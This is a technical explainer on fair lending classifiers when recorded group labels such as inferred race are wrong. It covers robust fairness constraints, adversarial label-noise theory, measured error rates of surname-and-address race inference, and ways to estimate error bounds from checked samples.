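When the lender compares two groups, a single limit on all errors is more precise than a separate limit for each group. In the last example, 10 wrong labels could lower the true ratio to 0.73. If the lender converted the same 1% into separate limits, they would be about 1.25% for group A and 5% for group B. It would then have to plan for rates of 51.25% and 35%, a ratio of 0.68, although 10 errors can't shift both rates that far at once.

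DRO has no accuracy guarantee, and Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi state that in one example it returns a classifier whose accuracy is arbitrarily close to one half, about the same as a coin toss. The limits derived earlier for DRO show how this can happen.

Suppose two groups have 500 applicants each, half of each group would repay, and the features identify exactly which applicants would. A perfect classifier approves 50% of each group, so it is also perfectly fair. All the group labels are correct, but the lender knows only that up to 3% may be wrong, so it sets γ at 0.06 for both groups. It wants no group's approval rate to be more than 2 percentage points below the overall rate.

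Since γ exceeds this tolerance, DRO permits only classifiers that approve either everyone or at most 2% of applicants. The best of these approves 20 repayers and refuses everyone else, so it is 52% accurate. As the tolerance shrinks, the best achievable accuracy approaches 50%. The error-tolerant program would return the perfect classifier.

A loss this large is unusual because it requires a classifier that is highly accurate and already fair, and a lender that keeps its tolerance even after seeing that it would refuse almost everyone. If the lender raised the tolerance to 6 points, DRO would return the perfect classifier too. The problem also disappears if the lender compares true positive rates, because a perfect classifier satisfies that robust constraint under any labels. But the condition that causes the problem, an error bound larger than the tolerance, is easy to meet when a lender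 wants groups to be within a few points of each other.

### When the adversary can replace whole records

*Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) studies malicious noise, in which each record is independently open to replacement with probability μ. An adversary can replace the features, outcome and group label of these records but can't choose which records are open to replacement.

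They prove that some learning problems defeat every training method, however much data the lender has. With a probability of at least one half, the adversary raises the gap in approval rates by at least

μ / (2s(1 − s)(1 − μ)),

up to a maximum of 100 percentage points, where s is the smaller group's share of the population. With μ at 1%, the gap grows by 3 points if the smaller group is 20% of the population, 11 points if it is 5% and 51 points if it is 1%. The error rate rises at the same time, by about μ unless the group is tiny.

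The proof again uses two populations that the adversary can make look the same. They differ only in two rare kinds of applicant. In one population, the first kind belongs to the minority and repays, while the second belongs to the majority and defaults. In the other, these roles are swapped. The adversary adds records from whichever population isn't real, so the lender has to guess which kind to approve. If the lender guesses wrong, it makes errors on both kinds and refuses the whole minority.

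A lender that monitors only accuracy can miss unfairness. In a second construction, the lender's classifier is as accurate as possible, but the gap in approval rates is still μ/(2s) larger than necessary. If the group's share is 20% and μ is 1%, that is 2.5 percentage points.

For equal opportunity, the damage depends on the share of the population that belongs to the group and would repay. If that share is 10%, an adversary with a μ of 1% can add about 5 percentage points to the gap in true positive rates.

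These results show that bad cases exist, but not how common they are. Konstantinov and Lampert point out that a trivial classifier is fair whatever the adversary does, so their proofs have to restrict which classifiers the lender may use. The paper also gives training methods whose extra unfairness is of order μ/s, the same order as the lower limit, but the constants differ widely. For a group of 20% and a μ of only 0.1%, the lower limit is 0.3 points, while the methods guarantee only that the extra unfairness is at most 12 points. That guarantee also assumes that one classifier is best for both accuracy and fairness.

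This adversary can change outcomes and features, so the damage it does doesn't prove that wrong group labels alone are as harmful. The impossibility results of Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi do apply to wrong group labels alone, because their adversary changes nothing else. It can, however, choose which records to change.

### Randomised classifiers

Some of the lost accuracy comes from requiring a classifier to give identical applicants the same answer. In the earlier example, where the denoised method rejected a perfect classifier, every alternative had an error rate at least 25 percentage points higher. If the lender could refuse a random fifth of group A's repayers, the reconstructed ratio would be exactly 0.8 and the error rate would be 5%.

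Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, study this kind of randomisation. Their lender usually follows an ordinary classifier, but with probability p it ignores the classifier's answer and approves the applicant with probability q. It can choose different values of p and q for each group. The extra error under malicious noise then depends on the fairness criterion:

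- For demographic parity, it is of order μ, the same as without any fairness constraint.
- For equal opportunity, it is of order √μ, and no classifier can do better in general.
- For equalized odds, it can be large even when μ is very small.

The lender can protect demographic parity by reversing few decisions, because the groups that are easiest to distort contain few people. The adversary can change a group's apparent approval rate by at most μ/((1 − μ)s + μ), where s is the group's share of applicants. If s is 20% and μ is 1%, the limit is 4.8 percentage points. The lender can offset that change by reversing decisions for 4.8% of the group, or about 1% of all applicants.

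The square root for equal opportunity arises because the lender can choose between two remedies. It can approve everyone in the smaller group at random, at a rate equal to the larger group's true positive rate, which lowers accuracy by at most the smaller group's share, s. Or it can adjust the larger group to match the smaller group's distorted rate, which lowers accuracy by an amount on the order of μ/s. The smaller of these two losses is greatest when s is about √μ, and the loss is then also about √μ. With μ at 1%, that is about 10 percentage points, compared with 1 point for demographic parity.

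Under equalized odds, random decisions for the small group no longer protect the large one. If the adversary makes repayment in the small group look unrelated to the features, the lender can't approve that group's apparent repayers at a higher rate than its apparent defaulters. Equalized odds then rules this out for the large group too, which makes the classifier useless for everyone.

Blum and colleagues contrast their results with a constant loss of accuracy that they attribute to Konstantinov and Lampert. Konstantinov and Lampert's theorem for demographic parity is milder than that. The error it shows to be unavoidable is at most μ/(1 − μ), although the unfairness can become very large.

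Randomisation reduces the loss of accuracy but doesn't make the classifier fair to the true groups. Blum and colleagues require it to be fair on the corrupted data and use the clean data only to measure its accuracy. In the example above, the smaller group's true approval rate could still differ from its apparent rate by 4.8 percentage points. The lender would also have to know each applicant's group when deciding, and accept that two identical applicants from the same group may get different decisions.

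## How large real labelling errors are and whether they are random

In most real records, errors in group labels are not random. If they were, a lender could correct its fairness tolerance precisely. When analysts infer race from names and addresses, about 15% to 19% of the labels are wrong, and a person's chance of getting a wrong label depends on income, neighbourhood and marriage. Such errors can shrink, exaggerate or reverse a measured gap between groups.

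### Race inferred from names and addresses

The standard method in US lending is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It takes the share of people with a surname s who belong to each racial group r, and multiplies it by the share of that group's members who live in the area g:

P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) · P(g | r).

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black. If 1 in 10,000 of all white people and 4 in 10,000 of all Black people live in an area, white and Black residents with this surname are in the ratio 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 4, so each has a 73% probability of being Black. In an area where the white and Black rates are swapped, the probability is 14%. Analysts usually choose the most probable group, so they would record everyone with this surname as Black in the first area and as white in the second. A variant called BIFSG also uses first names.

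Argyle and Barber (2023), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, applied BISG to the 2018 voter files of Florida and North Carolina and also used party registration to predict race. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, applied BIFSG to 1.85 million voters in the 100 North Carolina postcodes with the most voters. Both papers compared the predictions with voters' self-reported race. The table gives miss rates and false-inclusion rates in percent.

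| Group | Florida: miss | Florida: false inclusion | N. Carolina: miss | N. Carolina: false inclusion | 100 postcodes: miss | 100 postcodes: false inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7 | 13 | 7 | 12 | 9 | 14 |
| Black | 34 | 21 | 34 | 21 | 35 | 26 |
| Hispanic | 15 | 18 | 24 | 40 | 21 | 26 |
| Asian | 48 | 43 | 34 | 48 | 43 | 33 |

Overall error rates of 15% to 19% look tolerable only because most voters are white. BIFSG labelled only 64.7% of Black voters correctly. The 73.9% that Xin and colleagues give as the accuracy for Black voters is the share of people labelled Black who are Black.

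False-inclusion rates also depend heavily on a group's size. Argyle and Barber report wrong inclusions as a share of everyone outside the group, and the table converts these figures to false-inclusion rates. BISG labelled 3.7% of non-Hispanic voters as Hispanic in Florida and 1.5% in North Carolina. But Hispanic people make up 17% of voters in Florida and 3% in North Carolina, so the false-inclusion rate is more than twice as high in North Carolina.

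Newer methods reduce some of these errors. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) finds that machine learning consistently beats BISG at labelling individuals, though every method's performance varies substantially between states. *NY Real Estate Racial Equity Analysis via Applied Machine Learning* (2025) cites a test in which BISG labelled 41.8% of non-white people as white and a newer model 17.8%. But fewer misses can mean more false inclusions. Argyle and Barber fed BISG's probabilities into a second model along with neighbourhood income and other data. In Florida this cut the miss rate for Black voters from 34% to 23% but raised the false-inclusion rate from 21% to 25%.

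More complex methods can also do worse. In *Imputing Race*, Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026) compared seven methods on 267,212 loans whose borrowers had reported their own race. The loans came from the Paycheck Protection Program, a US pandemic scheme for small businesses. NamePrism, a machine-learning classifier built to recognise nationalities, labelled 3% of borrowers as Black when 24% were, so it missed more than four-fifths of Black borrowers.

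### Photographs and official records

Labels based on photographs can be much more accurate than BISG. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, matched about 28,000 borrowers from the same loan programme to their LinkedIn photographs. A classifier labelled each borrower as Black or not, and people reviewed the labels. The correlation with borrowers' own reports was 0.87, compared with 0.52 for BISG. If the photograph labels and the borrowers' reports put the same share of borrowers in the group, this means a miss rate of at most 13%. The sample leaves out everyone without a matching online profile. In a second dataset, more than 90% of firms had no match.

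Official records range from very accurate to almost useless. *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards* compares the race that observers recorded for 966,152 US veterans with the veterans' own reports. For white veterans, the miss rate was 2% and the false-inclusion rate was 3%. For the roughly 2,500 Black Hispanic veterans, the rates were 73% and 80%.

Error rates can also differ widely between two populations in the same system. *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* reports a miss rate of 7% for white people who were serving or retired. Among family members, the rate was 45% for Black people and 87% for Hispanic people, counting missing labels as misses. Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024), in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, surveyed 4,333 participants in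 three health systems. The child's recorded race exactly matched the parent's answer in 78% of cases in the best system and 41% in the worst.

Court and prison records have similar problems. In *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith (2024) linked justice records to Census Bureau data on race and found that the two disagreed for 17% of defendants and 10% of prison inmates. Most of the disagreements involved people whom the Census data identify as Hispanic, Asian, Pacific Islander or Native American.

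### Who gets the wrong label

BISG's errors are closely related to neighbourhood income. Argyle and Barber found that it missed about half of Black voters in census tracts with median incomes of $50,000 to $60,000, and nearly all of them in the wealthiest tracts. It was most likely to mislabel White voters in the poorest tracts. BISG relies on the neighbourhood when a surname is ambiguous, so it mislabels people whose race differs from that of most of their neighbours.

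This matters to a lender because income also affects approval. Suppose half of its Black applicants live in poorer areas, where BISG misses 20% of them and the lender approves 40%. The other half live in richer areas, where BISG misses 50% and the lender approves 80%. The true approval rate is 60%, but the rate among the applicants whom BISG labels correctly is 55%. Although the errors depend on income, they distort the rate far less than in the worst case, where the lender approves every applicant whom BISG misses and the rate among the rest is 38%.

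Labelling errors can also depend on gender. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, tested BIFSG on more than 38 million voters in the six US states that record self-reported race. It missed 45% of Asian women and 35% of Asian men, and 21% of Hispanic women and 14% of Hispanic men. Much of the difference arises because many women take a husband's surname. Among Hispanic women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared the new one, BIFSG labelled 11% correctly from their current surname and 51% from their earlier one.

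These women also differ from other women of their race in outcomes that analysts measure. Among Asian women registered with one of the two main parties, 35% of those with a white partner were Democrats, compared with 52% of those with an Asian partner. An analyst who misses the first group will therefore overestimate Democratic support among Asian women.

In Lebanon, a similar error comes from the place of registration instead of the name. Women keep their surname when they marry, but the state moves their registration to the husband's home locality. Dasanaike found that a method using both name and locality correctly predicted the religious sect of 89% of women registered under their own sect, but only 29% of those registered under another. Predictions from the name alone were correct for 52% of the second group.

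### How dependent errors distort a measured gap

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of how much dependent errors can distort a gap. A lender approves everyone in a high-income neighbourhood and nobody in a low-income one. An analyst labels each resident as a member of the neighbourhood's larger group.

| Neighbourhood | True group A | True group B | Recorded group | Decision |
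|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 70 | 30 | A | approve all |
| Low income | 30 | 70 | B | refuse all |

The true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points, but the recorded gap is 100 points. Both groups have a miss rate and a false-inclusion rate of 30%. Random errors at those rates would shrink the gap to 16 points. A lender that assumed random errors would divide the recorded gap by 0.4 and get an impossible 250 points. An error bound of 0.30 is exactly large enough, because each recorded rate is 30 points from the true rate.

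In a second example, the lender favours group B slightly within each neighbourhood. It approves 70% of A and 80% of B in the richer one, and 20% of A and 30% of B in the poorer one. The true gap is 10 points and the recorded gap is 46.

Chen and colleagues propose counting each person partly towards both groups, in proportion to the probabilities. In the richer neighbourhood, everyone would count as 70% A and 30% B. This gives exactly 40 points in the first example but 18.4 in the second. They prove that, with enough data, the error in group j's estimated rate is

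−E[ Cov(1{G = j}, Ŷ | Z) ] / P(G = j),

where Z is the information used to infer the group, here the neighbourhood, and 1{G = j} is 1 for members of group j and 0 for everyone else. The error is zero if membership is unrelated to the decision among people with the same Z.

Chen and colleagues inferred race from census tract alone for about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, then compared the results with self-reported race. Labelling only applicants whose most probable group passed a threshold overstated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, because Black and Hispanic applicants had lower approval rates in tracts where their own group was the large majority. Higher thresholds increased the overstatement, and raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants with no label from 6.5% to 63%. Partial counting understated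 the gaps, because in most tracts lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

Xin and colleagues separate the effect of random labelling errors from that of errors related to the outcome. They gave each North Carolina voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same postcode, age group and sex. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' by self-reported race, and $3.42 higher by BIFSG's labels. When they replaced each premium with the average for the voter's self-reported race, so that errors within each race were unrelated to the premium, the gap by BIFSG's labels was only $1.71. Premiums were higher in postcodes with many Black residents, where BIFSG tends to label people as Black. Related errors may widen the gap less for decisions that depend less on the postcode.

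The direction of the distortion is hard to predict. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez measured which borrowers got their loans from online lenders. BIFSG overstated the gap between Hispanic and white borrowers by more than 40%, while NamePrism understated it by about 30%. BIFSG also reversed the gap between Black and Hispanic borrowers.

One correction, called BIRDiE, assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. In the same loan data, it came within a few percentage points of the true gaps between white, Black and Hispanic borrowers, but did worse for gaps involving Asian borrowers. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez attribute this to Asian surnames also indicating country of origin. Dasanaike found that BIRDiE also erred for Asian voters, estimating a 9.4-point gap in Democratic registration between women and men when the true gap was 5.2 points.

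A lender can also create the dependence itself. In applications to an online marketplace for small-business loans, Greenwald and colleagues found that the approval gap between Black and other applicants was 1.3 points when race was measured with BISG and 2.3 points when it was measured from photographs. Their model offers a possible explanation, which is that a lender whose regulator uses BISG gains credit for approving anyone BISG rates as likely to be Black, including white people in Black neighbourhoods. In the model, errors unrelated to approval would hide about 20% of the true gap, but in the data 43% was hidden. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove that lenders behaved this way. A classifier trained to be fair to the recorded groups could have the same effect without anyone intending it, if its features help to predict the recorded label.

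*Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) studied child-protection investigators in Michigan, who record a child's race and also recommend whether to place the child in foster care. The investigators' label differed from the self-reported race in school records for 9% of white children and 11% of Black children. The mislabelled children appeared to be at lower risk of future maltreatment. These errors hid about 24% of the racial disparity in placements among children with the same risk.

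### When the true label is also a judgement

All these error rates depend on treating one label as true, and that choice is open to dispute. Greenwald and colleagues argue that there is no single true race. A person's own answer is the usual standard, but a photograph may be a better guide to discrimination by people who judge race by appearance. Baron and colleagues also don't treat self-reports as the ground truth. For young children, the standard is often a parent's answer.

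The US Census has changed what it records as race. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez recount that census workers recorded race by observation until 1950, and that people first reported their own in 1960. Respondents could choose more than one race from 2000, and the 2030 census will combine race and ethnicity in one question. People who don't fit the main categories are the hardest to label. BISG, for example, missed more than 99% of voters who had reported their race as "other".

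An observer's label can also depend on who the observer is. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez cite evidence that mortgage lenders are more likely to contradict an applicant's own answer when the lender belongs to a different racial group, so errors in home-loan data may depend on the loan officer. They also cite evidence that some highway patrol officers deliberately misreport race to conceal bias.

Better data would not remove the disagreement between self-reported and perceived race, so a lender has to choose which one to treat as the true group before it can estimate an error bound. If it wants to prevent discrimination by appearance, perceived race is the true group and self-reported race is the noisy label. If it cares about both definitions, it can impose the fairness constraint under each.

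### Which assumption each kind of label supports

Only labels that people randomise for privacy clearly support the assumption of independent flips.

A lender that infers group labels from names and addresses can treat the table of error rates as known if it can check a sample from the same population. A table from another state could badly mislead it. Of the people labelled Hispanic, 82% were Hispanic in Florida but only 60% in North Carolina. Soft assignments are a safer way to use the table than inverting it. Inversion assumes that errors are independent and requires a majority of each group to be labelled correctly, which BISG only just achieves for Asian voters in Florida.

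A checked sample could provide a table for photographs too. Greenwald and colleagues warn that very bright or dim lighting can cause errors in face recognition. Lighting may differ between kinds of loan applicants, so it is safer not to assume that these errors are random.

Official records justify at most a bound on the share of wrong labels, unless someone has checked them in the same institution and population. This applies especially when the person who records the group also makes the decision, because the errors may then depend on the outcome or even be deliberate. The adversarial method suits deliberate errors in principle. But if 17% of labels are wrong, as in the court records, its fairness guarantee requires that the people in each group who receive favourable decisions make up more than 34% of the whole population, which is impossible for a small minority.

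The measured errors imply very large bounds for DRO. For Black voters in North Carolina, a bound based on the miss rate would be about 0.35, several times the tolerance a lender would usually want.

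## Choosing and estimating the error bound

The DRO guarantee holds only if the error bound γ is at least as large as the distance between a group's true and recorded distributions. A lender can't observe that distance, so it usually checks a sample of labels and calculates an upper limit on the error rate. This works poorly for small groups. If a lender checks 500 records and finds that 5 of the 50 people in the smaller group have wrong labels, the measured error rate is 10%, but the lender can't safely set γ below about 0.24.

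### What a wrong bound does

If γ is too small, the guarantee is void, but the possible shortfall is still limited. The robust constraint keeps the recorded approval rate at or above r − α + γ_j, and the true rate can be lower than the recorded rate by at most the actual distance, d. Therefore

true rate of group j ≥ r − α − (d − γ_j).

If a lender sets γ at 0.10 when the actual distance is 0.15, the group's rate may fall 5 percentage points further below the overall rate than the lender's tolerance allows. For true positive rates, this excess is divided by the group's base rate, so it could be 20 points if a quarter of the group would repay.

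If γ is too large, the lender loses accuracy unnecessarily. Suppose the records place 1,000 of 10,000 applicants in group B, the overall approval rate is 70% and the tolerance is 10 points. Raising γ from 0.10 to 0.20 increases the share of the recorded group B that the lender has to approve from 70% to 80%. The lender must then approve 100 more people in B and, to keep the overall rate at 70%, refuse 100 more in A, contrary to the classifier's estimates of who will repay.

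A lender is more likely to notice when the bound is too large, because accuracy falls or training fails to produce an acceptable classifier. The lender cannot tell from the data that the bound is too small, because the recorded groups satisfy the constraint either way.

### Estimating the bound from a checked sample

Suppose the lender obtains the true groups of 500 applicants chosen at random.

| | Recorded as A | Recorded as B | Total |
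|---|---|---|---|
| True group A | 445 | 5 | 450 |
| True group B | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 450 | 50 | 500 |

Only 2% of the labels are wrong. The miss rate and the false-inclusion rate are both 1.1% for group A and 10% for group B.

The lender should set γ to upper confidence limits for these rates rather than to the rates themselves, because another sample of 500 might have contained two errors in group B, or nine. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) method finds the error rate at which a sample with this few errors would be very unlikely. For example, if the true rate were 23.6%, a sample of 50 would contain five or fewer errors only 1.25% of the time.

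The 1.25% comes from dividing a 5% risk by four, because the lender needs limits on four rates, the miss rate and the false-inclusion rate of each group. If each limit fails with probability at most 1.25%, the chance that any fails is at most 5%. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) combines exact limits in the same way and points out that the rates need not be independent. This matters here because the five people missing from group B are also the five wrongly included in group A.

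Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit that is easier to calculate but looser. If the lender checks n people and permits a risk of β, it adds √(ln(1/β) / (2n)) to the measured rate. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) uses a two-sided version to limit the sampling error in a group's approval rate, and notes that it remains valid when people are sampled without replacement.

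| Group | Checked | Wrong | Error rate | Exact upper limit | Hoeffding upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 450 | 5 | 1.1% | 2.8% | 8.1% |
| B | 50 | 5 | 10% | 23.6% | 30.9% |

Group B is a tenth of the applicants but accounts for almost half of the average error bound, which is 0.9 × 0.028 + 0.1 × 0.236 = 0.049. The smallest tolerance the lender can certify for approval rates is therefore 4.9 percentage points, compared with 2 points if it knew the error rates exactly. If a quarter of applicants would repay, the smallest tolerance for true positive rates rises from 8 points to about 20.

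Checking more people lowers the limit slowly. If the error rate in group B stayed at 10%, the limit would be 15.8% with 200 members checked and 13.4% with 500. Finding 500 members by random sampling would take about 5,000 checks. Even with no errors among 50 people, the limit is still 8.4%. To justify a γ of 0.01, the lender would have to check 436 members of the group and find no errors.

Checking mainly people recorded in group B would measure that group's false-inclusion rate well, but it wouldn't solve the problem because group B's missing members are recorded in group A. Each percentage point of error in group A's records represents 9% of group B. If the lender checked 250 people from each recorded group and found three errors in A, the upper limit on A's error rate would be 3.8% instead of 2.8%.

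A lender normally has just one estimate, and *Access Denied* (2025) shows how unreliable an estimate from a single small sample can be. When an auditor's sample shrank by 70%, the median estimates of unfairness stayed within the full audit's confidence interval, but on average only 68% of the individual estimates did.

Removing doubtful labels may do less harm than keeping wrong ones. In the face-image test from *FairSplit*, fair training had no benefit when 30% of the group labels were wrong, but it reduced the demographic parity gap from 52.8 points to 28.0 when 30% were missing. The test removed labels at random, however. If a lender drops only uncertain labels, the people whose labels remain may be unlike the rest of their group.

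### The objection that the bound is too loose

One NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper objected that the bound in Lemma 1 is generally loose and hard to calibrate. The lemma uses a group's miss rate to bound the distance, so the bound depends on how many labels are wrong but not on how different the mislabelled people are.

When errors are random, the error rate can be a loose bound. Suppose 10% of the people recorded in group B are a random sample of group A. The recorded distribution for B is then 90% B and 10% A, so its distance from the true one is 10% of the distance between the two groups. If the distance between the groups is 0.3, the correct γ is 0.03, less than a third of the error rate.

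The reviewer also doubted that a lender without true labels could justify any limit tighter than the one implied by the groups' sizes. That limit is nearly useless for a small group. If the labels had nothing to do with the true groups, a group that makes up 10% of the population would have a miss rate of 90%.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the looseness of Lemma 1 can make DRO too conservative, "suggesting a need to better calibrate the DRO neighborhood". Collecting more unchecked records wouldn't help, because γ doesn't shrink as the main dataset grows. Taturyan and colleagues make the same criticism of DRO sets with a fixed radius.

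Another reviewer asked what happens when the estimate is far off, and suggested holding the label noise fixed, varying the bound, and plotting the classifier's error against its fairness violations. The published experiments vary the amount of noise instead.

A lender that can also see its decisions about the checked people can test a finished classifier more tightly. Suppose it approves 60% of the people recorded as group B, and 30 of the 50 checked people who truly belong to B. With γ at 0.236, the true approval rate could be as low as 36%. The exact lower limit calculated directly from the 30 approvals, at the same 1.25% risk, is 43%. For this limit to hold, the lender must keep these 50 people out of the training data and use them to test only one classifier. Training still needs γ, because the bound it gives covers every classifier at once. The direct test isn't available in Wang and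 colleagues' setting, because the checked dataset contains only the two group labels.

### Checked samples that don't match the main data

An upper confidence limit accounts for random sampling error, but not for the bias that arises when the sample comes from a different population from the one of interest. Wang and colleagues leave such mismatches to future work.

Samples of volunteers often don't match the population. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* gives the example of YouTube, which asks creators for demographic information, and warns that relying on people who are willing to answer biases the sample. People who hide their group from the lender's records may also decline to answer a survey. Suppose 60% of group B respond, and 10% of those who respond have a wrong label. If the lender knows nothing about the other 40%, all of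 them could have wrong labels, and the miss rate could be as high as 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 100% = 46%.

Wang and colleagues suggest census data as another source for estimating the bound. If a lender assigns everyone in a postcode to its most common group, the census shows how often that is wrong among residents. In the earlier example of four postcodes, a quarter of each recorded group was mislabelled. Suppose the group shares in that example came from the census, but group B made up half of the actual applicants in the second postcode instead of 40%. Then 30% of the people recorded in group A would have the wrong label, and a γ of 0.25 would be too small.

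Some methods estimate the error rate without true labels by measuring how often several noisy labels agree. Two labels that are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, disagree for 18% of people, so a lender that observed 18% disagreement could infer the 10% error rate. This fails if the labels share a source. Two guesses based on the same address tend to be wrong about the same people, so they disagree less often and the estimated error rate is too low.

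A group's false-inclusion rate also drifts as the group's size changes, even if the labelling process stays the same. In the checked sample, 1.1% of group A and 10% of group B were recorded in the wrong group. If group B later shrank from 10% to 5% of applicants and nothing else changed, its false-inclusion rate would rise from 10% to 19%, and a γ of 0.10 would no longer be enough. The worst-case audits of Ehyaei and colleagues don't cover this drift, because they treat the recorded groups as correct.

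The lender has to repeat the check when the applicants or the labelling process change, but not when it retrains its classifier, because γ doesn't depend on the classifier. Repeating the check makes each limit looser. With four checks a year, 16 limits must hold at once, so each may fail only 0.3% of the time. Five errors among 50 people would then give a limit of 27%.

### Legal limits on collecting true labels

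A US car lender generally can't ask applicants their race or sex. To check its labels, it has to either use an exception, such as the one for certain self-tests, or estimate the error rate on people who aren't its applicants.

The European Union's data protection law gives special protection to sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health, but in 2026 the EU relaxed its rules on processing such data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and took effect on 27 July, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The new Article 4a, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lets providers of high-risk AI systems "exceptionally" process sensitive data to the extent strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards. The amendment also extends this permission to organisations that use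 high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems.

The strict-necessity test is the main obstacle to a large checked sample. In a January 2026 opinion, summarised by the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to keep the test. According to PwC's *EU’s Digital Omnibus offers AI regulatory relief, but questions remain*, the proposal would also require an organisation to show that synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't do, keep the sensitive data from other parties and delete them once it had corrected the bias. After deleting the data, the organisation would have to collect new labels to check for drift.

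Article 4a permits organisations to use sensitive data but doesn't oblige anyone to provide them, so the problem of relying on volunteers remains. Organisations also face little immediate pressure to act, because the rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 at the earliest, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

A separate proposal to amend the EU's general data protection law would be less help than Article 4a to a lender that wants to check labels. The proposal concerns sensitive data that end up in AI training sets, whereas Article 4a covers the deliberate use of such data to counter bias, as ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains. The proposal isn't yet law. EU governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the German site netzpolitik.org's news page *Digitaler Omnibus*.

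Xin and colleagues suggest audits by trusted third parties and privacy-preserving ways of linking datasets. Either could suit this task, because the lender needs only the four counts in a table like the one above. An outside body that already holds the true labels could compare them with the lender's records and return those counts.

### Fairness in rankings

AUC is a common measure of quality for systems that rank cases instead of giving yes-or-no answers. It is the probability that the system scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1 and random ranking gives 0.5. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies DRO to this measure. One of its applications is deepfake detection, where the detector should score fake images above real ones.

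With two groups there are four group AUCs, because the positive and the negative case can each come from either group. For example, one compares fake images of women with real images of men. The fairness constraint requires that no group AUC exceed the overall AUC. Since the overall AUC is a weighted average of the four, they must all be equal.

Label errors compound because each comparison involves two people, and a pair belongs in a different category if either label is wrong. If the error rates among the positive and negative cases are q and q′, the error rate for pairs is

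1 − (1 − q)(1 − q′).

An error rate of 1% for individuals thus becomes 2% for pairs, 10% becomes 19%, and 30% becomes 51%. At the 35% miss rate measured for Black voters, 58% of the pairs within that group would be affected. Wu and colleagues prove versions of Theorem 1 and Lemma 1 for pairs, using the pairs' error rate as the bound. Like Lemma 1, their lemma assumes that the errors don't change the groups' sizes.

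Their robust constraint has no tolerance, so no useful but imperfect model can satisfy it, by the same averaging argument that limits the tolerance for approval rates. The adversary can raise each group AUC by replacing wrongly ranked pairs with correctly ranked ones, so to satisfy the constraint, every recorded group AUC has to be below the overall AUC. But the overall AUC is the average of the recorded group AUCs, so they can't all be below it. Only a perfect ranking or a model that gives everyone the same score can satisfy the constraint. In practice, the constraint pushes the model towards fairness during training but doesn't guarantee it.

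### Results on Adult, Bank and Default

Wu and colleagues tested the method on three standard datasets: Adult (people's incomes), Bank (a bank's marketing calls) and Default (missed credit card payments). The groups were men and women in Adult and Default. In Bank, one group was people under 25 or over 60, and the other was everyone else. Wu and colleagues flipped a share of the group labels at random before training, then used the correct labels to measure the violation, which is the largest difference between any group AUC and the overall AUC. They averaged the violation over three runs.

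| Dataset | Labels flipped | No fairness constraint | Better of two earlier methods | New method without DRO | New method with DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 10% | 0.079 | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.033 |
| Adult | 20% | 0.089 | 0.037 | 0.039 | 0.033 |
| Adult | 50% | 0.077 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.032 |
| Bank | 10% | 0.157 | 0.098 | 0.092 | 0.088 |
| Bank | 20% | 0.159 | 0.107 | 0.087 | 0.105 |
| Bank | 50% | 0.157 | 0.095 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
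| Default | 10% | 0.070 | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| Default | 20% | 0.057 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| Default | 50% | 0.072 | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.024 |

The DRO version had a lower violation than both earlier methods on every dataset and at every noise level, usually by a small margin. On Adult, the violation stayed between 0.032 and 0.036 instead of reaching zero. With 10% of labels flipped, its overall AUC on Adult was 0.906, compared with 0.916 for the model without a fairness constraint.

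The 50% rows cast doubt on what the tests measure. When half of all labels flip at random, the recorded gender carries no information about the true one, so a constraint on the recorded groups can't target the gap between men and women. Yet on Adult, the version without DRO still had less than half the unconstrained model's violation, so most of the improvement must have some other cause. *FairSplit* controls for this by shuffling the group labels. Its method then did no better than ordinary training, so its gains did come from the labels.

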